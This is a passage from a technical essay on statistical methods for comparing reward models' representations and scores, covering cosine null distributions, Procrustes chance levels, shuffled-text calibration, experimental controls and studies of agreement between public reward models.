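This is the share of the total variance that lies along the head. An average share, 1/4,096, gives the same result as the uniform null, while a share of 3% gives the cosine a standard deviation of 0.17.

There is some evidence that the share is large in reward models. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that training turns the head towards a direction along which the differences between preferred and rejected answers vary strongly. The derivation doesn't establish this. It sets the average difference to zero, although much of what a head learns comes from that average. It also doesn't specify the value of a constant, which works out as −1/4, and with a negative constant the equation's only solution is a head of zero.

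Luo and colleagues' experiment is more convincing. They took a finished reward model built on Llama 3 8B and used the first principal component of the differences as a new head. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, this head scored 0.869, compared with 0.862 for a head trained on the same activations. In this model, then, the direction with the most variance also predicts preferences well. One would expect this after training has pushed preferred and rejected answers apart. The uniform null would be far too narrow for a head close to this direction.

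An analyst can simulate the null for a mean difference without estimating Σ. They choose the positive example in each pair by coin toss, recompute the mean difference and take its cosine with the head. Repeating this a thousand times gives a null distribution that keeps the real head and the real differences and randomizes only the labels. Comparing the observed cosine with this distribution shows whether the labels matter, but not which quality they captured.

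Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, makes a similar case for word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Quigley compares each measured property with its value in random normal data that is either spread evenly in all directions or has the same covariance as the embedding. Quigley considers an excess over the evenly spread data weak evidence by itself. Earlier researchers took a low value of one of these properties, a ratio, as a sign of tree-like structure. For embeddings scaled to unit length, this ratio was within two standard deviations of its average in data with the same covariance but no other structure.

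Quigley also recommends checking that the simulated data have the same effective dimension as the real data. This matters most when there are fewer texts than dimensions. The estimated covariance then covers too few dimensions, so the null distribution for a cosine is too wide and real similarities may be missed. The usual fix is to blend the estimate with a covariance that spreads variance evenly across all dimensions, but this can make the null too narrow.

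### Concept directions and the reward head

Nadaf's mean-difference directions for six concepts show how much the choice of null affects whether a cosine looks larger than chance. The table gives each direction's cosine with the same model's reward head and its slope, the rise in score per unit of the direction added.

| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
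| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

Both models have 4,096 dimensions. Under the uniform null, Skywork's cosine of 0.340 for agreement is about 22 standard deviations from zero, and ArmoRM's cosine of 0.080 for helpfulness is about 5. Even ArmoRM's smallest cosine, for formality, is 3 standard deviations from zero, so all twelve cosines look significant.

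If the effective dimension is 50, a value chosen for illustration and not measured in either model, Skywork's agreement cosine of 0.340 is only 2.4 standard deviations from zero. Its hedging cosine is 1.7 standard deviations from zero, which misses the usual cutoff, and ArmoRM's 0.080 is 0.6, which is well within the range chance produces. Skywork's agreement cosine passes the cutoff if the effective dimension is above about 33, and its hedging cosine passes above 64, but ArmoRM's 0.080 passes only above about 600. The Skywork results could well pass a fair test, but ArmoRM's probably wouldn't. Relabelling Nadaf's contrast pairs at random would settle whether either model's cosines exceed chance.

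The slopes add little information beyond the cosines. For all six concepts, dividing the Skywork slope by the cosine gives a value between 2.82 and 2.95. A nearly constant ratio is expected if Nadaf added the directions at the last layer, the library's default. Only a normalising step and the head follow that layer, so adding one unit of a direction v changes the score by about w·v, which is the length of w times the cosine. In that case, the straight lines in Nadaf's dose-response plots mostly reflect the head's linearity. Adding the directions at an earlier layer would be a stronger test, because the layers after it could alter their effect.

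In ArmoRM, the slope divided by the cosine varies from 0.05 to 0.10. This variation might be expected because the library's average head only approximates the effective head for each prompt. A concept could also have a low cosine with the average head but a high cosine with a single objective.

### Why confidence and hedging both raise the score

In Skywork, all six concept directions have clearly positive cosines with the head. These include confidence and hedging, which are roughly opposites, so one would expect their directions to have opposite effects on the score. One explanation is that all six directions share a component, like the one that may raise the cosines between Nadaf's four quality directions.

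To see how large this component could be, suppose the confidence direction is a shared part plus a confidence-specific part, and the hedging direction is the same shared part minus the same specific part. The shared part then contributes the average of the two cosines, (0.261 + 0.245)/2 = 0.253, and the specific part adds or subtracts half their difference, 0.008. Nearly all of both cosines would come from the shared part. The specific parts of the real directions need not be exact opposites, but measuring the cosine between the two directions would be a direct check, since a strongly positive value would mean they share a large component.

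*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes a similar problem with raw activations. They all contain a common component that dominates their cosines, so one has to subtract it before comparing them. This can't be the cause in Nadaf's case, because anything present in every activation cancels out in a difference between two averages. The shared part must come from a difference between the positive and negative examples that is common to all six concepts. For instance, the positive examples might be longer, more fluent or better answers.

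Nadaf's separate tests with matched texts fit this explanation. Skywork gave a lower score to the more confident version of an answer and to the longer one, although the directions for confidence and verbosity both raise the score. But these tests used only two pairs for confidence and three for length, so they are weak evidence. Another possible explanation is that Skywork rewards different qualities in different contexts, such as confidence about settled facts and hedging about uncertain ones.

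Subtracting the average of the six directions from each of them forces the adjusted directions' dot products with the head to add up to zero, so some concepts will appear to lower the score even if none does. It is better to estimate the shared component from other concepts, or from pairs that differ only in general quality, and subtract that. Writing contrast pairs that compare confident and hedged versions of the same answer would be better still.

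### Searching for the best match

An analyst who compares many pairs of directions and reports the highest cosine needs a higher threshold. In d dimensions, the chance that a random cosine exceeds t falls roughly as e^(−dt²/2). Among M independent comparisons, about one will exceed t when M × e^(−dt²/2) = 1, which gives

largest cosine ≈ √(2 ln M / d)

Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers. With d = 4,096, the formula gives 0.058 for the largest cosine among them, nearly twice the 5% cutoff for a single comparison. This is a slight overestimate at this size, since the largest of 1,024 independent cosines is typically about 0.05 and exceeds 0.058 about one time in ten. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the comparisons aren't independent and the largest cosine produced by chance is typically even lower.

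Cai and colleagues prove more precisely that, among n random directions in d dimensions, d times the largest squared cosine is close to 4 ln n − ln ln n, provided n doesn't grow too fast compared with d. This agrees with the simpler formula, because n directions form about n²/2 pairs. In their example of 50 random directions in 30 dimensions, the largest cosine can reach about 0.6.

If activations are concentrated in a few dimensions, the low-dimensional case is more relevant. With an effective dimension of 50, a search over 1,024 pairs of layers would typically find a cosine between 0.4 and 0.5 even if no directions matched. An analyst can avoid this by choosing the layers in advance. If a search is unavoidable, the analyst should run the same search on every simulated data set and compare the best real match with the best simulated ones.

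### Angles between subspaces

Some comparisons involve several directions at once. For example, ArmoRM's 19 objective directions span a subspace of up to 19 dimensions, which an analyst may want to compare with a subspace from another model after mapping both into the same coordinates. This comparison requires a list of principal angles because, as *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) points out, a single angle can't describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other.

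The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the pair already chosen, and so on. For example, two different planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line, so their first principal angle is 0. Their second is the angle between the planes.

If the columns of matrices A and B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, one matrix for each, then the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles. The squares of these cosines add up to the total overlap, which *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses to compare the features that a weak and a strong model rely on. The overlap ranges from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to the dimension of the smaller subspace, when it lies entirely inside the other.

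For two uniformly random subspaces with k and l dimensions, the total overlap averages kl/d, because each of the kl dot products between their unit basis vectors has an average square of 1/d. Two random 10-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions thus have an average overlap of about 0.02 out of 10. The largest cosine is much bigger than this average, because the first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) gives the exact distribution of the squared cosines and an approximation for the largest. For these 10-dimensional subspaces, the largest cosine is typically about 0.09, an angle of 85 degrees. If the activations effectively use only 50 dimensions, the average overlap rises to 2 out of 10 and the largest cosine to about 0.75, or 42 degrees, so a first principal angle of 42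 degrees between two models would not be evidence of a match.

The same null applies to angles close to 90 degrees. A uniformly random direction in 4,096 dimensions would be about 87 degrees from the space spanned by a dozen axes, and closer to 90 degrees from the space spanned by fewer. On the prompts with fixed answers, Guda measured an average of 83.8 degrees between the direction of a model's predicted token and the axes along which activations vary most, which is, if anything, slightly smaller than chance would give. Guda interprets this angle as a sign that models keep their predictions apart from other variation. Oskin warns that such angles are easy to over-read and recommends comparing them with a matched null.

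### Significance and size

A cosine can be far larger than chance would produce and still be small. If two directions have a cosine of c, a fraction c² of each one's squared length lies along the other. Under the uniform null, chance would almost never produce a cosine of 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions, but two directions with that cosine are still 84 degrees apart and share only 1% of their squared length. About 12% of the squared length of Skywork's agreement direction lies along the head (cosine 0.340), compared with 0.6% for ArmoRM's helpfulness direction (cosine 0.080).

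The cosine itself is the better measure of a direction's effect on the score. If the head acts directly on the activation, a step along a direction with a cosine of 0.1 raises the score a tenth as much as an equally long step along the head. Skywork's agreement direction therefore has about a third of the largest possible effect, even though 88% of its squared length is at right angles to the head. An effect of that size might matter to an auditor looking for qualities that inflate a score, but a claim that two models represent helpfulness along the same direction would require a much higher cosine.

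## Separating real convergence from artefacts of the alignment

A Procrustes fit produces some agreement even between models with nothing in common. Shuffling the texts gives a baseline for this agreement, and correcting for it removes a good part of the best-known evidence that large models converge. But almost any two language models exceed this baseline, whether or not they have learned anything about preferences. Showing that reward models share a representation of preferences therefore requires stricter comparisons and, ideally, a set of reward models trained for the purpose.

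### Agreement created by the fit

Let s again be the Procrustes cosine, the sum of the singular values of XᵀY for centred and scaled activations. Even unrelated models get a positive s, although it should be 0. Suppose the activations of models A and B are independent standard normal numbers in d dimensions. Before scaling, each entry of XᵀY/n is an average of n random products, which typically differs from 0 by about 1/√n. The rotation aligns these chance correlations so that they all count as agreement.

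Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, work out the total. When d is large and n is much larger still, the singular values of XᵀY/n lie between 0 and 2√(d/n), and their density has the form of a quarter circle. Their average is (8/3π)√(d/n). There are d of them, and scaling divides their sum by d, so

s ≈ (8/3π)√(d/n) ≈ 0.85√(d/n).

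With 4,096 dimensions and 40,960 texts, the chance level s is about 0.27, so directions from two unrelated models appear about 74 degrees apart instead of 90. Halving s requires four times as many texts, and bringing it below 0.05 requires about 290 texts per dimension, or 1.2 million in this case.

With fewer texts (n) than dimensions (d), the chance level for large d is 1 − n/(4d). This gives 0.75 when n equals d and 0.94 for 1,024 texts in 4,096 dimensions. The chance level approaches 1 as n shrinks, for the same reason that small sets of value directions nearly always fit.

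Real activations vary much more along some axes than others, but replacing d in the formula with the effective dimension to account for this can make the estimated chance level far too low. In the earlier example with a single strong axis and an effective dimension of about 123, the formula would give 0.05 for 40,960 texts. The actual chance level is about 0.25, because the sum of singular values includes small contributions from all 4,095 weak axes.

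Pospisil and colleagues also measured the problem in two image-recognition networks, comparing 100 neurons from each and using 432,064 images to establish the true similarity. With small samples, the usual estimate was up to three times too high. The error also had a correlation of −0.31 with the effective dimension of the chosen neurons, so a difference in similarity between two pairs of networks may reflect only a difference in dimension. Their alternative estimator has much less bias, but its results vary more from sample to sample.

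The same inflation affects value directions. A mean difference is a weighted sum of the texts' activations, so a rotation that moves A's activations towards B's also moves A's mean difference towards B's. For independent normal data, the expected cosine between A's rotated mean difference and B's own is exactly s if both are computed on the texts used to fit the rotation. With 40,960 texts, two unrelated models would show a cosine of about 0.27, which is 17 standard deviations from zero under the uniform null. Computing both directions on texts left out of the fit brings the expected cosine back to zero.

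### Why wider models look more alike

Other similarity scores have chance levels too. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these levels distort comparisons between models of different sizes. For n samples of independent activations with unit variance in d dimensions, they prove that the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix add up to d²/(n − 1) on average. CKA divides this sum by the product of the Frobenius norms of each model's covariance matrix. Each norm is about √d when n is much larger than d, so the chance level of CKA is about d/n.

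CKA and the Procrustes cosine have different chance levels because they summarise the same singular values differently. CKA in effect averages their squares, and the average square is d/n. The Procrustes cosine averages the singular values themselves, which are typically around √(d/n). With ten texts per dimension, chance gives about 0.1 for CKA and 0.27 for the Procrustes cosine.

Gröger and colleagues extend the d/n rate to Procrustes scores by analogy, but it doesn't apply to the cosine, s, or to the score they use, which is 1 minus the Procrustes distance divided by the size of one matrix. When the two matrices have equal size, their score is 1 − √(2 − 2s). For unrelated models, this score also grows roughly with √(d/n), rising from −0.41 with unlimited texts to −0.21 with ten texts per dimension. This doesn't undermine their correction, which estimates the chance level from the data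 without using either rate.

Neighbourhood overlap measures the share of each text's k nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its k nearest in the other. For unrelated models compared on n texts, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), whatever the models' width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 texts, that is about 1%.

Width inflates similarity scores even when two models really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that for two models with a fixed amount of shared signal, measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows and the number of texts stays the same, regardless of the true value. Larger models are usually wider, so raw CKA can rise with model size even if the models are no more similar. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and reporting the best match among all pairs of layers favours deeper models because the highest score tends to rise with the number of pairs compared.

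### Calibrating against shuffled texts

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by destroying the pairing between texts and recomputing the score:

1. Compute the score s with the texts correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each text in model A is paired with a random text in model B, and compute the score again, refitting any map. Repeat this K times, with K at least 200.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5%. With K = 200, this is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores.
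4. Report the calibrated score, which is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s)/(K + 1). If two pairs of models both have a raw score of 0.60, but τ is 0.50 for the wide pair and 0.10 for the narrow pair, their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.56 respectively.

If the analyst reports the best match among all layers, the shuffled comparison has to include the same search. For each shuffle, the analyst applies the same reordering to every layer of model B, recomputes the score for every pair of layers, and records the highest. Calibrating each pair first and then picking the highest result still leaves the score too high.

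In simulations with unrelated data, the calibrated scores stayed at zero and false positives stayed at or below 5%. For CKA, the results closely matched those of an existing analytical bias correction. The method assumes that the texts are interchangeable, so when they come in groups, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling only in ways that preserve the grouping. This matters for preference data, where every text shares its prompt with at least one other.

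### The Platonic and Aristotelian hypotheses

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They found that the representations of more capable language models were more similar to those of vision models.

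Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with calibrated scores. They ran 1,024 images through 17 vision models and the matching texts through 12 language models. For each of the 204 vision-language model pairs, they took the best match among layers. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
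| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration removed much of the trend in scores that compare the overall arrangement of items, but little of the trend in neighbourhood overlap. A version of CKA that depends on the exact distances between very close items showed no agreement beyond chance for most pairs of models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

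The evidence against a global trend is weaker than it looks in the table. The Procrustes figures cover only 48 of the 204 pairs, those with vision models from one family, because the calculation is slow. The choice of pairs affects the result. A score mathematically identical to linear CKA fell from 0.92 to 0.31 on those 48 pairs, compared with 0.86 to 0.45 on the full set. All the correlations are also based on only 12 language models. With 12 independent observations, a correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, which includes both no trend and a strong one.

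The correction may also hide a trend. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that calibrating a maximum over layers can by itself remove the growth in CKA, so global convergence remains an open question. For example, if one pair of layers scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.60 with a chance level of 0.60, the highest score only equals the highest chance level. The calibrated result is then zero, even though the first pair agrees far beyond chance. Choosing layers in advance avoids this problem.

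*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) challenged the Aristotelian reading on different grounds. Neighbourhood overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so a difference between the two scores could come from either property. The paper therefore introduced a global score that ignores distances. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest network of links that connects all the items.

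On the same 204 pairs, this score also generally rose with capability after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbourhood overlap was 0.968. You et al. then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. At a setting where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.39, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. Some fall was inevitable because the weights can only lower the score. The relation with capability also weakened for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

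The minimum spanning tree largely reflects local structure, though, because it always includes the link between an item and its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links therefore join nearest neighbours, which may explain much of the 0.968. The finding about distances doesn't depend on this, and it matters most for value directions because the angles between directions depend on distances. Two reward models could represent the same answers as most alike and still have quite different angles between their helpfulness and safety directions.

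### Why shuffled texts are too weak a comparison

All 204 pairs of vision and language models agreed significantly more than shuffled pairs on both global and local scores. Most had p-values near 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles allow. These models process different kinds of input, and none was trained to predict preferences. Since they pass this test, two reward models built from language models will almost certainly pass it too.

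Scoring higher than shuffled texts shows only that the two models' activations for the same text have something in common. Two models can do this just by placing French texts near other French texts and code near other code. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) measured this kind of agreement among 16 language models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The study ranked all pairs of sentences by distance within each model and correlated the rankings between models. The average correlation on ordinary web text was about 0.53, while shuffling would give roughly zero.

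The agreement was much weaker among sentences that the models considered similar. When Wu and Khosla restricted the comparison to the closest 0.5% of neighbours, the correlation fell to about 0.10. Distances vary less within such a small group, which lowers a correlation by itself, but the result is still a warning for reward models. Two answers to the same prompt are usually close together, so models could agree on the broad arrangement of texts and disagree on the differences that decide which answer is better. (This doesn't contradict Gröger and colleagues, who studied whether agreement grows with capability, not whether it is higher locally or globally.)

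The correlation was 0.50 among sentences with the same meaning but different wording, close to the 0.48 for a varied set, and 0.33 among sentences with the same syntax but different content. So language models agree on some finer distinctions even without reward training.

Two networks may score as similar even if neither has been trained. A sufficiently wide random linear map roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so two such maps would arrange the same inputs in roughly the same way and score higher than the shuffled comparison. Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero when they ran the same inputs through pairs of unrelated random networks, but this can't hold for all random networks.

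### A ladder of controls

A better baseline for the agreement between two reward models is the agreement found when only some of its possible causes are present. Each control below either keeps more of the ordinary similarity between language models than shuffling all the texts does, or checks for a more specific artefact.

| Control | What higher agreement than the control rules out |
|---|---|
| Texts re-paired within each prompt, map refitted | A match that needs only topic, language and format |
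| Preference labels shuffled | A map that carries any division of the texts across equally well |
| Random directions with the same covariance as the activations | A match that arises because both directions lie along the strongest axes |
| Directions for length or topic | A match no better than for any conspicuous property of a text |
| The two base models before reward training | A match inherited from pretraining |

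All of these comparisons should fit the map on one set of texts and compute the directions on held-out texts. *Double Trouble* (2026), a study of bilingual pretraining, for example, fits a rotation on one set of English words and then compares the models on semantic contrasts among other concepts. For reward models, the held-out texts should also include other domains. A map fitted on general conversation could be tested on programming questions or medical advice, and a match that disappears there is specific to the original kind of text.

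Wu and Khosla describe another variation that keeps the map fixed but changes the texts for one model only. Using their distance rankings, they found that changing a sentence's logical scope reduced agreement much more than changing its syntax, the roles of its participants or its discourse structure. A similar test for reward models could change a single number in a correct answer to make the answer wrong without changing its length or topic.

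**Re-pairing within prompts.** With two answers per prompt, the analyst tosses a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the two answers in model B, then refits the map. Because about half the prompts now have the wrong pairing, differences between answers to the same prompt cancel out on average, while everything the two answers share remains. The analyst then uses the new map to carry model A's original preference direction to model B. If the cosine is as high as before, similarity between prompts was enough to produce it. Data with more answers per prompt would make this control more reliable.

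*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compares directions for emotion in two languages. It shuffles the labels within each language separately, refits both directions and recomputes the cosine, which averages zero because the two shuffles are independent. This test is too easy when two reward models read the same texts. A good map between the models takes every text to roughly the right place, so it also roughly preserves the mean difference between any two groups of texts, even arbitrary ones. The analyst should therefore use the same shuffled labels for both models. The resulting cosines measure how well the map preserves an arbitrary division of the texts, and the cosine for the real preference direction has to be higher.

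The same paper includes a second test, for whether the directions differ. It pools the data from both languages, splits the pool at random and refits a direction on each part. These two directions should nearly coincide, so the languages differ if the cosine between their own directions is well below the cosine from the random split. An analyst could run the same test on two reward models after mapping them into common coordinates. A cosine of 0.5 might well pass both tests, which would mean that the models share part of a direction but not all of it.

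A Procrustes rotation usually matches best the axes along which activations vary most. If both models' preference directions lie mostly along these axes, they may match for that reason alone. To check for this, the analyst draws random directions from a normal distribution with model A's covariance, rotates each into model B's space and takes its cosine with B's preference direction.

Directions for length and topic show how well the map between models carries over properties that have no necessary connection with quality. If the cosine after mapping is 0.7 for length and 0.6 for preference, the result is weak evidence that the models share anything specific to preferences. The preference direction may also partly encode length. Estimating it from pairs of answers with equal length handles this more cleanly than subtracting a length direction, which removes only the part of length that lies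 along that one direction.

The most demanding control is to repeat the whole comparison on the two base models. The analyst runs the same texts through them and computes mean differences with the same preference labels. (Reward heads can't be compared this way because the base models don't have them.) If the cosine is 0.60 before reward training and 0.65 after it, nearly all the agreement was already present in the base models.

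Noise can distort a comparison of the cosine between two models' directions before and after reward training. Training pushes preferred and rejected answers apart, which should make the mean difference easier to estimate. Suppose the reliability of the directions rises from 0.6 to 0.9 in both models while the true cosine stays at 0.70. The observed cosine would rise from 0.42 to 0.63, making it look as if reward training had brought the models together. The analyst should therefore correct both cosines for split-half reliability before comparing them.

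### A crossed design with twelve reward models

These controls can show that two reward models agree more than their base models did, but not whether the increase depends on shared preference data or how much two reward models would differ if only the random seed changed. Answering those questions requires several models that differ in known ways.

A small version of such an experiment would train three reward models for each combination of two base models and two preference data sets, giving 12 models and 66 pairs to compare. The three models in each combination would differ in their random seed, which sets the starting reward head and the order of the data.

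| What the two models share | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Base model and data | 12 |
| Base model only | 18 |
| Data only | 18 |
| Neither | 18 |

Suppose the average cosines, from top to bottom, are 0.90, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.45. Sharing a base model then raises the cosine by 0.35 when the data differ, while sharing data raises it by only 0.05 when the base models differ. The 0.45 for models that share neither could reflect convergence, but only to the extent that it exceeds the cosine for the untrained base models.

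The analyst should fit a map for every pair of reward models, including pairs with the same base model, even though those may already have nearly the same coordinates. Otherwise the flexibility of the fit would raise the measured similarity only for pairs with different base models. Using base models of equal width would also help keep the chance level similar across pairs.

The 12 pairs that differ only in seed show the most agreement we can expect. *Double Trouble* uses a similar baseline, reporting how far disagreement between its models exceeds the average disagreement between runs trained on English alone. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used different seeds to test the similarity scores. They removed principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the weakest, until the change exceeded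 the typical distance between two seeds. With CKA, they had to remove 97% of the components, which reduced the accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on the activations from 80% to 63%. With the Procrustes distance, they had to remove about 85%, which reduced accuracy to 70%. Two models can therefore be as similar as two seeds on either score even when one lacks much of the information in the other.

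Ding and colleagues also took ten BERT models pretrained from different seeds and fine-tuned each with ten further seeds, for 100 models in all. A similar design for reward models could separate the effects of the pretraining seed from those of the reward-training seed, although pretraining ten large models would be expensive.

The 66 pairs are not independent, because each model appears in 11 of them. If one model's training run goes badly, all 11 of its cosines fall. An ordinary significance test on the pairs would count those drops as separate evidence and could give a p-value that is much too small.

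The solution is to permute the labels of models instead of pairs. To test the effect of shared data, the analyst keeps each model's base label, shuffles the data labels among the six models built on each base, and recomputes the difference between the "data only" and "neither" averages after each shuffle. There are 20 ways to divide six models into two labelled groups of three, so the two bases together allow 400 labellings. Swapping the two data labels throughout leaves every pair in the same category, so there are only 200 distinct results and the smallest possible p-value is 0.005. To test the effect of a shared base model, the analyst shuffles the base labels among the six models trained on each data set.

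More seeds would make these tests more sensitive, but the results would still apply only to the chosen base models and data sets. All 18 pairs that share neither a base model nor a data set involve the same two base models. If those two are unusually alike, perhaps because their developers trained them on much of the same web text, all 18 cosines will be high.

Two base models from different developers usually differ in both architecture and pretraining data, so the design can't separate their effects. Adding a third base model with the architecture of the first and the pretraining data of the second could separate them. With two data sets and three seeds, there would be 18 reward models and 153 pairs. Higher agreement between the first and third bases than between the first and second would suggest an effect of architecture, and higher agreement between the second and third would suggest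 an effect of pretraining. LLaMA and its open reproduction, OpenLLaMA, are already close to a pair with the same architecture and separate pretraining. However, one set of three base models would give only one comparison of each kind, so a general conclusion would require several sets.

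## How far reward models agree in their scores, and how much the base model explains

Comparing two reward models' scores is the natural first test of what they have in common, because it doesn't require mapping one model's activations onto the other's. In the studies below, public reward models rank roughly 60% to 78% of answer pairs in the same order. Part of the disagreement comes from their base models, since a reward model can keep a leaning of its base model even after training on tens of thousands of human comparisons. Part also comes from the preference data, because people favour different things in different data sets.

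### Measuring agreement between rankings

Raw scores from different reward models aren't on a common scale, so researchers usually compare rankings. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of items that two models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. For example, a τ of 0.55 means that the models agree on the order of 77.5% of pairs and disagree on 22.5%. If the two sets of scores are jointly normal, their Pearson correlation is sin(πτ/2), which is 0.76 for a τ of 0.55.

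Another measure of agreement is how often two models choose the same best answer from a set. This is closer to how developers use reward models, but the result depends on the size of the set. Two unrelated models would agree by chance half the time when choosing from two answers and about 6% of the time when choosing from sixteen.

### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

For *Helping or Herding?*, a team at Google pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text. The team then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

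These models scored almost the same on accuracy, the usual measure. At the largest size, they picked the answer people preferred in 71.4% of new comparisons between summaries and 69.2% of those between dialogue replies, with standard deviations below one percentage point. But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement, since two models that are each right 71.4% of the time could agree on as few as 43% of pairs.

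The table shows how often two of the largest reward models chose the same best answer. "Same run" means the two models share a pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

| Answers to choose from | Summaries, same run | Summaries, different runs | Dialogue, same run | Dialogue, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| 8 | 66% | 50% | 64% | 54% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

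Changing the pretraining seed noticeably lowered agreement, even with the same architecture, text source and preference data. Larger models were more accurate but didn't clearly agree more. From the smallest size to the largest, the share of cases where models from different runs chose the same best response out of sixteen fell from 45% to 40% for summaries and rose from 41% to 44% for dialogue.

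The models also agreed less on unusual text. As the team trained a language model to write summaries that one reward model scored highly, the reward models' rankings of those summaries became less correlated, especially between models from different pretraining runs. Yet all five models in an ensemble shared some mistakes. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After the team trained a chatbot to score highly with an ensemble of five reward models from different pretraining runs, about half of its answers contained lists.

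### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared ten public reward models by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. Two of the models had the same developer and preference data but different base models. The highest-scoring token was "LOVE" for the one built on Gemma and "freedom" for the one built on Llama. The lowest-scoring tokens were slurs and words for violence for the Gemma model, and mostly fragments of computer code for the Llama model.

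To find out why some rankings were more alike than others, the team computed τ for all 45 pairs of models and tried to predict it from four properties: whether the two models share a base model, whether they share a developer, how close they are in size, and how close they are on the RewardBench leaderboard. A follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, reports that sharing a base model explains about 27% of the variance in τ when it is the only predictor.

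With all four properties in one regression, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all the explained variance and the base model's effect was not significant at the 5% level, so the 27% is not a separate contribution of the base model. The best-fitting regression included both closeness on the leaderboard, with a coefficient of 0.69, and a shared base model, with a coefficient of 0.05.

These ten models can't separate the two explanations, however. The closeness measure is 1/2 for neighbours on the leaderboard and falls to 1/4 for models three places apart. All nine pairs within three places of each other share a base family, and seven of them are the only pairs among the ten models that share the same version and size of base model. The apparent effect of leaderboard position could therefore come from a close match between base models. Ordinary p-values also overstate the evidence, because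 the 45 pairs involve only ten models.

Single tokens are unusual answers, so Christian and colleagues also had the models rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had compared in pairs. The average τ was 0.55 between two reward models, but only 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five of the ten models, "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for ArmoRM, and "Sports bra" for another Llama model.

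Models may agree partly because they make the same mistakes. The visitors ranked "Black people" at about 200, but the models ranked it at 6,591 on average. The visitors aren't a representative sample, and they also saw pictures, but neither fact obviously explains such a large gap. Christian and colleagues suspect that minority groups are mentioned too often in the rejected answers of preference data.

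### Agency, communion and the base model

In the 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues replaced individual words with lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and another covers communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). They tested the same ten models on 54 prompts, made up of 27 wordings of a question about the best thing and 27 of a question about the worst. These prompts test whether the result depends on phrasing, but not whether it extends to other topics.

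For the best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma, which ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The average ranks differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks were normally distributed, a random rank from the family that ranked a category higher would be above one from the other family about 61% of the time. The difference was easier to see among the ten highest-scoring tokens, which included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words in the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama models.

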